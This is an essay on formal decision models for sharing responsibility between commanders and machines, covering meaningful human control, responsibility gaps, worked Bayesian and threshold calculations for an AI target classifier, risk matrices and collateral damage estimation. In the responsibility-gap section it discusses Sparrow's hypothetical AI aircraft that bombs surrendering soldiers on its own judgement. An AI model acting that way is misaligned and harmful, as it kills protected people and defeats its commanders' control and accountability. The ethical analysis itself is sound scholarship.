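# Formal decision models for sharing responsibility in human-machine military command

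## Command, decisions and the kinds of responsibility

Formal decision models for military command are explicit procedures for deciding what a force should do and who may approve it. Some are tables that match the risk of an operation to the rank of the officer who can accept it. Others are numerical limits, such as a number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must approve a strike, or equations that weight the possible results of an action by their probability. The newest are AI systems that nominate targets from sensor data. Armed forces use these models because commanders must make grave decisions quickly, with poor information and through large organisations. A model also affects who answers for the result, because it fixes in advance part of what an officer would otherwise judge on the spot. It may leave a clear record of who judged what, or let everyone involved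 blame the procedure.

### Command and delegation

Command is the authority to direct military forces, with the duty to answer for what they do. Control is steering those forces once they have their orders, by following reports and correcting the plan. The two terms usually appear together as "command and control". *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the authority that a designated individual exercises over assigned resources to accomplish a mission.

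That definition involves only one individual, yet the same researchers hold that modern command has no single decision-maker. They draw on an analysis that divides the route to an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war, through strategy and target selection, to the strike itself. People at each stage decide with whatever information reaches their level. This leads to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to attribute moral responsibility to any one of them.

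Since no commander can make all these decisions in person, commanders delegate, giving subordinates the authority to decide certain matters within limits. A military maxim holds that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. This is because delegating is itself a decision the commander makes. Suppose an artillery officer shells a village. He is responsible for choosing the target, but the brigade commander who gave him authority to fire is still responsible for choosing him, his instructions and the checks on him. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are also liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them.

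A machine does not fully fit this pattern because, unlike the artillery officer, it cannot explain itself to an inquiry or go to prison. So only a person can answer for a task that a commander hands to a machine.

### From information to execution

In a headquarters, staff officers usually gather reports, analyse them and draw up options; the commander chooses; units carry out the choice and report back. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. Nobody knows whether there are families inside, so the analysis concerns how likely that is. The soldiers see three options: destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Whoever holds engagement authority, the power to approve an attack, would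 decide on an air strike. Armed forces assign this authority to a stated level of command.

Decision support systems, software that gives people assessments or recommendations to act on, are used mostly at the information, analysis and options stages of this path. Although they do not control weapons directly, even a system that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may lead people further down the chain to use force, as van Diggelen and colleagues point out. If such software had labelled the apartment building empty, an officer could have followed the correct procedure in ordering the artillery strike, but the most important judgement would have come from the software.

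Autonomous weapons are used at the execution stage, but they also take over some of the choice, because once launched they select and engage targets without further human intervention. How much of the choice they take over depends on the weapon. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they fired it. A naval mine that explodes at a certain acoustic signature has a looser description of its target, and an unmanned vessel instructed to attack whatever it classifies as a threat has a looser one still. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that nobody can draw a sharp line along this spectrum. They explain that armed forces want such weapons because an enemy can jam radio links, some combat is too fast for a remote operator, and a swarm of robots would need too many operators.

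The same researchers distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control allows time for thought but little knowledge of the circumstances, while real-time control allows the reverse. A casualty threshold and a rule that engineers write into software are both prior control, because somebody did the moral thinking earlier, about situations they had to imagine.

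### Four kinds of responsibility

Someone who calls an officer "responsible" for a death in war may mean several things. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a post. A squadron commander is responsible for her squadron before anything has gone wrong. Causal responsibility is how much difference a person or machine made to the outcome. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for it. Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or payment under some body of law.

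Different parties can hold these kinds of responsibility, as shown by a case that builds on one in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). A computer in a fighter aircraft analyses radar data and shows the pilot moving icons that mark each object as friend or foe. Suppose the computer marks an airliner as hostile and the pilot, with seconds to act and no other means of checking, shoots it down. The pilot and the computer both have causal responsibility, because the airliner would not have been shot down without both of them. The air commander who brought the display into service and wrote the rules for firing has role responsibility, even if she was not on duty at the time. It is hard to blame the pilot morally, but an engineer who knew of the fault and kept quiet might be to blame, despite being outside the chain of command. If a prosecutor had to prove knowledge or intention, the engineer might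 be the only person who could be charged, but the pilot's government could still owe the families compensation.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The blameless pilot will have to explain the shot to a board of inquiry, while the guilty engineer may never face one. Because accountability depends on arrangements such as a record, a person with the right to ask questions, and a penalty, a decision procedure can strengthen or weaken it without changing anyone's moral guilt.

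### The loop and meaningful human control

Discussions of military machines usually describe the human's role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A system with a human in the loop acts only if a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, a weapon of the first kind holds its fire and one of the second kind shoots.

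Neither arrangement guarantees that the person understands what is happening. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observe that an operator may lack the information or the options to affect what matters, as when he only presses a button whenever a light comes on. An operator with power over events may still misjudge what the system can do. They add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a state that names a responsible officer without ensuring that he has them has treated him unfairly, and its courts may find the assignment hard to enforce. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of such a person, who is blamed for design faults in a system he never controlled.

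Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough information, time and power over a system to answer for its use of force. The phrase won wide agreement in the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their theory on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an act when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. This excludes, for example, acts done under a phobia or after brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from a single mind to an arrangement of operators, software and weapons, and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

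The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons turn. For the facts they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Take a method M for finding out whether children are present at a target. M tracks their presence if both of these statements are true:

- if children were present, M would report them;
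- if children were not present, M would not report them.

The conditional "would" matters here because good results in one setting do not show what a system would do in another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a classifier that correctly distinguished new photographs of wolves from those of huskies, but did so by tracking snow in the background. Software that scores well on a library of test targets could have the same defect, which would appear only when the surroundings changed. They accept that real systems are probabilistic and that users may have to set a threshold of sufficient reliability, though they do not propose one.

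The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any ill will. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine.

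A commander must do a lot to meet the condition. Under a list they take from Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, the general considers the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the need for closer supervision, the means of switching it off at once, its resistance to enemy tampering, and the training of the people who monitor it. For this reason they reject the view that a weapon stays under control so long as officers follow existing NATO targeting procedures. They also reject the opposite view, that a human must approve each attack shortly before it happens, because people can in principle exercise control further in advance.

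Meaningful human control in this sense ensures that someone can answer for a weapon's use, not that the use is right. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and sends it anyway for the advantage it brings satisfies both conditions and is plainly guilty. Van Diggelen and colleagues go further and require that only people make moral decisions. This is easier to state as a rule, but it depends on the line between making a decision and carrying one out, which they admit they cannot draw.

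### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which no single person can properly be held responsible. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004).

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it: they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so the operator answers when it works as specified and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
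3. A machine that learns during operation has no fixed specification of this kind. Its rules change with what it encounters, a neural network stores them in a form that nobody can read directly, and learning by trial and error makes some errors unavoidable.
4. For some of the machine's acts, therefore, neither manufacturer nor operator could have predicted or prevented what happened, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.
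5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work. The gap remains.

Most of Matthias's examples are civilian, such as a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive and makes him miss a meeting. The step from 3 to 4 is the doubtful one. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of the machine's performance because it cannot rule out a particular error. Yet people routinely take responsibility for risks they know only statistically. Gunners, for example, know how widely their shells scatter but not where the next one will land. An army can also freeze a system's software before fielding it. The part of the argument about learning in operation would then no longer apply, though the network would be just as hard to interpret.

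Sparrow applied the worry to war with a hypothetical atrocity. An aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they surrender. The AI had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and nothing malfunctioned. Sparrow starts from the premise that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for each death, since killing people without anyone answering for it treats them as vermin. He argues that the programmers, the commander and the machine all fail to meet this requirement. The programmers may have warned of the danger, and a system that learns will make choices they did not foresee, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander sent the aircraft, but if it really chooses its own targets, her order did not determine whom it killed.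 Holding the machine responsible would require that it could be punished, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that Sparrow does not expect machines to have. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Much depends on what Sparrow means by choosing. He concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who accepts the risk of stray shells is responsible for the people they kill. To excuse the commander, he needs a richer kind of autonomy, which he doesn't specify and which he says the weapons of 2007 lacked. He compares these future machines to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commander's control but understand too little to deserve punishment. The comparison may weaken his argument, since most people would think an officer who sent children to fight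 was even more guilty for what they did.

Sparrow thinks that requiring human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects faster combat and vulnerable radio links to push armies into dropping this requirement. The fighter pilot with the moving icons already makes the final decision, but she relies on an identification that she did not make.

### Replies to the argument

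The most common reply is that the people who design, deploy and order the system remain responsible for what it does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides the means to determine responsibility for autonomous robots. Something like this must be true of human subordinates at least, since a general does not determine what each private does but still answers for orders, training and supervision. *Find the Gap* (2024) disputes the first step of Matthias's argument, on the grounds that gaps in knowledge and control are routine among human beings too, and if they were enough to abolish responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

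Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises as a dilemma. If responsibility for the harm traces back to human beings, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it does not, and machines are not fit objects of blame, then the demand for a responsible party was misplaced and there is no gap to fill. Tigard also allows that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines. The second half of the dilemma would not persuade Sparrow, who can agree that nobody is a fit object of blame for the bombed column and reply that this is why no army should send the aircraft.

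Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck and still owes the parents an explanation. Many people are in the driver's position with an AI system, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users, so Kiener concludes that many are responsible, whereas Matthias concluded that no one was. On this view the commander, the programmers and the officials who certified the aircraft could all owe the soldiers' families an answer. This is less than Sparrow was looking for, because the answer may be only an honest account and an acknowledgement of one's part, without punishment. It also risks the opposite problem to Matthias's, diffusion of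 responsibility, in which so many agents are responsible that it is unclear what each has to account for.

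## Splitting a command decision into alternatives, probabilities and values

When many people and machines contribute to a strike, one way to track what each must account for is to divide the decision into parts and give each part an owner. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way to divide a decision. The decision-maker lists the alternatives and the possible results of each, estimates how probable each result is, and puts a value on it. The expected utility of an alternative is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by the probability of that result. Under the theory, the decision-maker should choose the alternative with the highest expected utility.

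Suppose a headquarters must decide whether to strike a vehicle that may be a rocket launcher. Its two alternatives, striking and holding fire, each have two possible outcomes. A strike either destroys a launcher or kills the people in some other vehicle. Holding fire either lets a launcher escape and fire its rockets or leaves a harmless vehicle alone. The staff therefore need the probability that the vehicle is a launcher and a value for each of the four outcomes.

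### How evidence changes the probability

The staff know from experience that about one in five such vehicles on this road is a launcher, so the prior probability, before any evidence about this particular vehicle, is 0.2. An AI classifier then examines drone video of the vehicle and flags it as a launcher. The classifier flags 90% of launchers, but also 10% of other vehicles.

It is tempting to conclude that the vehicle is 90% likely to be a launcher. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a lower figure. Of 1,000 such vehicles, 200 would be launchers and 800 would not. The classifier would flag 180 of the launchers and 80 of the others, so 180 of the 260 flagged vehicles would be launchers, or 69%. Writing L for "launcher" and F for "flag":

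P(L given F) = P(F given L) × P(L) ÷ P(F) = (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A flag is nine times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is not, so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, to 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69. The prior matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. On a road where one vehicle in twenty is a launcher, the same flag would raise the probability to 0.32.

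An analyst then gives her opinion, based on separate evidence such as intercepted radio traffic. She says "launcher" for 80% of launchers and 20% of other vehicles. She is less accurate than the classifier, but her errors are independent of its errors, so when it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, she is no more likely than usual to do the same. She would confirm 144 of the 180 flagged launchers and 16 of the 80 other flagged vehicles. Her confirmation therefore raises the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher to 144 in 160, or 0.90, and her dissent lowers it to 36 in 100, or 0.36.

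An analyst who only rereads the classifier's output and agrees with it would confirm all 260 flagged vehicles. She would confirm a flagged vehicle whether or not it was a launcher, so the probability that it is one stays at 0.69 and her measurable share in the outcome is zero. The record of the strike would show the same machine's flag and analyst's signature if she had assessed the vehicle independently. A commander who treated the signature as independent evidence would put the probability at 0.90. Many real analysts presumably fall between these two cases, since they have some evidence of their own but have also seen the flag.

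### The decision threshold

To turn a probability into a decision, the headquarters needs values. Let the two good results count as 0, a missed launcher as −1 and a wrong strike as −k, so that k is the number of times worse a wrong strike is than a missed launcher. If p is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher:

- the expected utility of striking is −k × (1 − p);
- the expected utility of holding fire is −p.

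Striking has a higher expected utility than not striking when p is above the decision threshold, k ÷ (k + 1). If a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold is 0.8, and the flag alone does not justify a strike. If a wrong strike is only twice as bad, the threshold drops to 0.67, and the flag is enough to justify one.

Equivalently, the commander should strike when the odds of a launcher are greater than k. Each state of the evidence therefore has a break-even ratio, which is the value of k equal to those odds.

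| Evidence | Probability of a launcher | Strike if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Flag, analyst dissents | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Flag only | 0.69 | 2.25 |
| Flag, analyst confirms | 0.90 | 9 |

When the flag is the only evidence, whoever sets the ratio determines whether the headquarters should strike. A duty officer who inherits a ratio of 2 from a policy written months earlier, and reads a probability of 0.69 on a screen, only has to compare that probability with the threshold the ratio implies. If the independent analyst is available, the headquarters should strike if she confirms and hold fire if she dissents, at either ratio. But if the ratio k were above 9 or below 0.56, nothing she could say would change the decision. A human check can therefore be useless even when the person is attentive and well informed.

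At a ratio of 2, a headquarters that strikes on the flag alone will hit the wrong vehicle in 80 of every 260 strikes (31%), even if everyone follows the procedure. Investigators looking into one of these mistaken strikes would need to ask who chose the ratio and whether that person knew the error rate it implied, since they would learn little from asking whether the duty officer followed the rule.

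Michael Santoro thinks this choice should always come early. His example in the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* is a white van in an area where intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. He argues that doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability should determine the balance between missed threats and harm to civilians, because individuals under time pressure will not set it consistently. He also argues that a last-minute human override is a poor safeguard, since the operator has no more information than the system and less capacity to process it. This fairly describes the analyst who rereads the output, but not the analyst with the radio intercepts, who should be able to stop the strike despite being less accurate than the classifier.

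### Assigning the parts to people and machines

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), use the standard division to propose a way of sharing decisions with machines. They ask which steps of a life-and-death choice humans and algorithms should each perform, rejecting the question of which of them should make the whole choice. Their example is a pilot hunting a surface-to-air missile system. She can attack from long range or go in closer, which is more dangerous for her but more likely to succeed. Each alternative has four possible results, depending on whether she destroys the missile system and whether she survives. She must estimate the probability of each result, then weigh the military benefit against lives, including her own and those of bystanders, on a single scale.

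Under the proposal, algorithms would do most of the work in the first three steps: listing alternatives, defining results and estimating probabilities. Real combat has far more alternatives than a person can work through. People also estimate probabilities badly, because they rely on examples that come easily to mind and neglect base rates, such as the one launcher in five. Only people would make the value trade-off, the fourth step. A commander could make it in advance, so the system could apply her values while acting at machine speed.

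She would do this by assigning points. In DeWees and colleagues' example, destroying an enemy aircraft carrier is worth 1,000 points and losing a fighter costs 500. The commander should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two at the cost of two fighters, since both score 1,000. If she is not, she should change the points. This works only if the values of separate gains and losses can simply be added. A commander might think the second carrier worth much less than the first, or the loss of her last two fighters much worse than the loss of the first two, and then no single pair of numbers would represent her view. More elaborate ways of eliciting values exist, but they require more from the commander.

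DeWees and colleagues expect that writing down the trade-off will make commanders more answerable. A commander would have to record, for example, that a pilot had a 12% chance of dying and that the target was worth that risk. They argue that as long as a trade-off can be traced to a decision-maker, that person bears the ethical responsibility, even if a subordinate or a machine acts on it in her absence. But a commander who sets the launcher ratio at 2 without knowing the classifier's error rates has approved a 31% rate of wrong strikes without considering it. She would fail the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because she does not understand what the system can do. She therefore needs to see the probabilities when she sets the values, even if a machine supplies them.

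Economists make a similar split. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) distinguishes prediction (inferring missing data) from judgement (specifying payoffs), and argues that cheaper prediction makes human judgement more valuable. In the launcher case, a better classifier would give the headquarters usable probabilities for more vehicles, and each vehicle would need a ratio.

An older model divides the work by stages of information processing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four classes of function that a designer can automate:

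1. acquiring information (the drone films the road);
2. analysing it (the classifier flags the vehicle);
3. selecting a decision or action (software compares 0.69 with the threshold and recommends holding fire);
4. carrying it out (a missile guides itself to the target).

The designer can set a different level of automation for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the third stage, the intermediate levels include keeping a human in the loop or on the loop. Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to choose levels mainly by their effects on the operator, such as workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. Jamieson and Skraaning later agreed with a critic that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

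Unlike the 2021 proposal, the stage model has no separate place for values. The ratio of 4 or 2 falls somewhere within the third stage, so a headquarters could have a human approve every strike while an engineer's default value for k determined what the software recommended. The 2021 proposal would make that default visible, but it covers in less detail what happens to the person who supplies a number and then watches.

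### The course-of-action matrix

Army staffs already use a simpler tool that separates options from values. Before a major operation, they develop several plans, called courses of action, test them in a war game, and compare them in a decision matrix, a table that scores each plan against a list of criteria. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a guide for staff officers, calls the matrix the best way to present the comparison but adds that no scoring method is best.

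The simplest technique is ranking. The best course on each criterion gets 1, the next gets 2, and the lowest total wins. The table below applies it to the launcher, where the two courses are to strike now or to wait for a second drone. The numbers follow a teaching example in Army Chemical Review (2016).

| Criterion | Strike now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the launcher | 1 | 2 |
| Sparing civilians | 2 | 1 |
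| Total with equal weights | 3 | 3 |
| Total with the first criterion doubled | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the second criterion doubled | 5 | 4 |

Doubling one weight makes striking the better course, and doubling the other makes waiting better, even though the facts about both courses stay the same. The weights have the same role as k in the threshold calculation, but they are harder to interpret. A k of 4 means that one wrong strike is as bad as four missed launchers, whereas a weight of 2 on a rank has no such meaning because ranks don't measure the size of the differences.

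The U.S. Army guide warns that ranking can make one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty. Suppose one plan uses 5,000 gallons and results in ten casualties, while another uses 5,001 gallons and results in none. Each ranks first on one criterion and second on the other, so they tie, and one gallon of fuel offsets ten casualties. They would still tie no matter how many more casualties the first plan caused. The guide also describes a "relative value" technique, which gives the worst plan on each criterion 0, the best 100 and the rest a proportional score. With only two plans, this produces the same tie. With more, it preserves the proportions within each criterion, but it still treats the full range in fuel use as equal to the full range in casualties unless someone adds weights.

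Training materials disagree about how far to trust the result. Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* teaches that ranking minimises "perceptual bias", whereas *Army Chemical Review* cautions that the inputs are largely subjective and that commanders cannot rely on the total alone. The caution seems better founded, since the choice of weights can change which course wins even when the staff ranks every course honestly.

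It therefore matters who chooses the weights and when. In the U.S. Army guide, the staff recommend the criteria, the commander approves them, and planners add weights if the commander wants some criteria to count for more. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, before the war game begins, the commander names his criteria, which include tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations and friendly casualties. Fixing criteria and weights this early makes it harder for a staff to adjust them until a favourite plan wins.

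Other methods leave more to the planner. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired US Army major, proposes using the operation's main risks as the criteria. Risks to the mission always get more weight than risks to the force, but whether they count twice or three times as much is "completely at the planner's discretion". He also advises leaving out things that planners cannot quantify, such as public sentiment. His method has no category for harm to civilians, so it would count only if it endangered the mission or the troops. A commander who approved a plan based on such a decision matrix would answer for a trade-off that a planner had made, partly by choosing the criteria.

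Software may soon fill in much of the table. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), most of them researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, imagine a system that generates, analyses and compares plans almost instantly. Officers would correct the plans, adjust the selection criteria by "upweighting" one objective or penalising danger to personnel, and make the final choice.

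### Whether the parts can be separated

All these schemes depend on people being able to supply the values while machines do the rest. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) casts doubt on this, describing a decision as the output of a process, like a recipe in which changing an early ingredient changes the final dish. If AI has shaped the information and the options, people have given up some control before anyone decides whether to use force. This could happen in at least three places in the launcher case.

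One is the list of alternatives. Suppose k is 4 and the software offers only "strike" and "hold fire". Given only a flag, striking has an expected loss of 1.23, measured in missed launchers, and holding fire one of 0.69, so the commander holds fire. Asking the independent analyst first and following her answer would reduce the expected loss to 0.38. If the delay adds less than 0.31, asking is the best alternative, but a commander who sees only two options cannot choose it.

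Adding an option can also do harm. Brender complains of staffs that present the plan the commander already wants along with two "throwaways". In the ranking matrix, a throwaway can decide the result. Suppose the equally weighted table also includes an artillery barrage, which would stop the launcher later than striking now but sooner than waiting, and would be the worst course for civilians. Striking now then wins with a total of 3, against 4 for waiting and 5 for the barrage. If the third option is instead a foot patrol, which is the slowest course and ranks second in danger to civilians, waiting wins with 3, against 4 for striking and 5 for the patrol. Whoever proposes the third option can therefore break the tie without changing the weights, even though nobody would choose that option.

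Choosing the classifier's alarm setting also involves a value judgement. Such software usually computes a score for each vehicle and flags those above a cut-off. A higher cut-off might flag only 60% of launchers and 2% of other vehicles. A flagged vehicle would then have a 0.88 probability of being a launcher, enough to justify a strike even when k is 4, but the system would miss 40% of launchers. The engineer who picks the cut-off is trading missed launchers against false alarms, which is the same trade-off the commander faces. The 2021 proposal would treat this choice as part of estimating probabilities and leave it to the machine.

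Categories raise a similar difficulty. "Other vehicle" covers both an empty lorry and a full bus. A commander might set k at 1 for the lorry and 7 for the bus, but if the classifier reports only "launcher" or "other", she has to guess an average. The order in which software lists options can also affect which ones a commander considers. McDowell and colleagues include a fictional account by a major whose system lists three plans by expected success rate. He studies the first two because they score much higher. If the system had sorted the plans by expected casualties, he might have studied different ones.

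Defenders of the division can accept all this and still keep most of the division. DeWees and colleagues concede that machines must "pick starting points" when they generate alternatives, and they want people to help pick them. They also want developers to show that the machine's lists and estimates do not favour wanton destruction. Brookings likewise expects people to keep deciding which data to collect and which predictions to make. Defenders must, however, weaken their original claim to say that the first three steps do involve value-laden choices, but that someone can identify these choices and assign each to a named person.

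Some of these choices have a technical remedy. If the classifier reports a calibrated probability for each vehicle instead of a flag, the engineer no longer sets a cut-off and only the commander's threshold remains. Throwaway options also don't affect how the other options compare under expected utility, as they can under ranking, because adding a bad option does not change the value of the others. For the other choices, staff can vary each setting and see whether the recommendation changes. Any setting that can reverse it, such as a missing option or a merged category, needs the commander's approval as much as the ratio does.

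This test reveals a feature's effect only if someone thinks to vary that feature. It would not reveal that a classifier had learned to recognise launchers by the kind of road they were parked on, because nobody chose that feature and so nobody would know to vary it. The reply is therefore stronger for a system whose options and categories people wrote down beforehand than for one that generates its own plans and takes only weights from the commander.

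Another drawback of explicit values is that officers who would have acted together without discussion may well disagree once they have to state a number. Brookings similarly warns that automating parts of decision-making can make it harder for an organisation to reach a decision. The arithmetic shows which disagreements would change the decision. Two officers who put the launcher ratio at 3 and at 8 would both hold fire on the flag alone and both strike if the analyst confirmed it, so they need not settle their difference. If one says 2 and the other says 3, they disagree about whether to strike on the flag alone.

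## Risk levels and casualty thresholds that decide who may approve

When officers disagree about whether a strike is justified, the higher-ranking officer usually decides. Generals do not have time to make every decision, so formal rules determine which ones go up the chain of command. The US military uses a risk matrix mainly for dangers to a force and its mission, and a separate method to estimate harm to civilians. Both leave the decision to a commander, but they determine which commander makes it and therefore who must explain it afterwards.

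### The Army risk matrix

Under the Department of the Army's *Risk Management* (2021), soldiers identify and assess a mission's hazards, develop controls, decide whether to accept the remaining risk, put the controls in place, and supervise the result. A control is any measure that removes a hazard or reduces its risk.

Planners determine the level of risk from a hazard by choosing one of five levels of probability and one of four levels of severity. The manual gives rough numbers only for the two highest probabilities. Without controls, a frequent event will happen within about 500 exposures to the hazard, and a likely event within about 1,000. A unit may or may not see an occasional event during a deployment. A seldom event usually requires several things to go wrong at once, and planners assume that an unlikely event will not happen. On the severity scale, a death or complete mission failure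 is catastrophic, a permanent partial disability is critical, an injury that costs working days is moderate, and an injury that needs only first aid is negligible.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
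| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose a company commander plans to send a convoy along a road where the enemy buries bombs. The manual gives such explosions as an example of a "likely" event, and a death would be "catastrophic", so the initial risk is extremely high. If engineers search the road first, he may lower the likelihood of an explosion to "seldom". The residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place, is then high.

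Whether he can accept that risk depends on the risk tolerance his superiors have given him. If his tolerance is medium, he must pass the decision to the next level of command. The manual leaves command policies and regulations to establish who may approve which risks, but it requires the approver to have both the authority to decide and the resources to implement the controls. A brigade commander, for example, might have helicopters that make the road journey unnecessary.

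The matrix does not measure what the convoy would achieve. Whoever receives the decision weighs the benefit separately and may accept even a high risk if the benefit is large enough.

A company commander who wants to keep the decision could be optimistic about the engineers and rate an explosion unlikely instead of seldom. The residual risk would then drop to medium, and he could approve the convoy himself. The paperwork gives some protection against this, because it would leave written evidence that he underestimated the risk. The standard worksheet lists each control, who is responsible for it and how they will carry it out, and the evaluation afterwards covers whether the residual levels were correct.

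Some of the categories contain a judgement about what is acceptable. The manual gives "unacceptable collateral damage" as an example of catastrophic severity, but "significant collateral damage" as an example of only critical severity. A staff officer who chooses between these words partly decides whether the harm to civilians is tolerable before anyone with the authority to accept it sees the case.

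### How a matrix can send a decision to the wrong person

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that such tables can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. This can happen in a coarse matrix that divides probability at 0.5 and loss at 50 on a scale of 100. The matrix rates a hazard low if each number is below its cutoff, medium if one is above, and high if both are.

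| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 49 | 24.0 | Low |
| B | 0.51 | 10 | 5.1 | Medium |

If junior officers may accept low risks and only senior officers may accept medium risks, a junior officer may accept A although its expected loss is almost five times B's. A is about as probable as B and much more damaging, so these ratings would not be justified even if an army reasonably wanted senior officers to review rare disasters whatever their expected loss.

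Adding more cells makes these errors smaller but does not remove them. Suppose two neighbouring cells both cover probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, one for losses of 40 to 60 and the other for losses of 20 to 40. A hazard in the higher cell with probability 0.42 and loss 41 has an expected loss of about 17, while one in the lower cell with probability 0.58 and loss 39 has an expected loss of about 23. Any two cells that share an edge contain pairs like this. Cox therefore set a weaker requirement, that every risk in the top rating be larger than every risk in the bottom one. He showed that this is possible only if no top-rated cell shares an edge with a bottom-rated one. The Army's matrix meets this condition, because no cell rated high or extremely high shares an edge with one rated low. It could still fail Cox's requirement, but nobody can check because most of its categories have no numerical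 boundaries.

Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He found that its ratings can be worse than random when the more probable hazards tend to be less severe. This pattern is common in military life, where sprained ankles are much more frequent than lost battalions.

He also complains that very different risks can receive the same rating, which clearly applies to the Army's table. Its catastrophic category has no upper limit, so a seldom event that would kill one soldier and a seldom event that would kill a hundred are both high risks, and the same officer may be entitled to accept either. The Department of the Army warns that the level is not an absolute measure of danger and that experience should "weigh higher than any set of alphanumeric codes". An officer can therefore refer the risk of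 a hundred deaths to a superior, but the matrix does not require this.

### The collateral damage method

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out how American forces made collateral damage estimates, forecasts of the harm an attack will do to civilians and civilian objects. The 2015 revision kept the method's five levels.

Most of the work is drawing circles on maps. For each weapon, a table gives a radius that combines the reach of its blast and fragments with its likely aiming error. An analyst draws a circle with this radius around the target and looks for civilians or protected buildings inside it. If there are none, the result is "low", and the method supports an attack under the restrictions of that level. If there are any, the result is "high", and the analyst goes on to the next level, which allows fewer ways of attacking.

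| Level | What the analyst checks | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether someone has identified the target, the rules of engagement permit an attack, the target also has civilian uses, or an attack could release toxic substances; whether anything protected is within a radius that covers nearly all conventional weapons | Nearly any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Whether anything protected is within the radius for precision-guided weapons | Nearly any precision-guided weapon |
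| 3 | The same for a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Whether nearby buildings would withstand the blast if the warhead exploded underground or inside the target | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | How many civilians the attack would kill or injure | The planned attack, if the estimate is no higher than a set limit |

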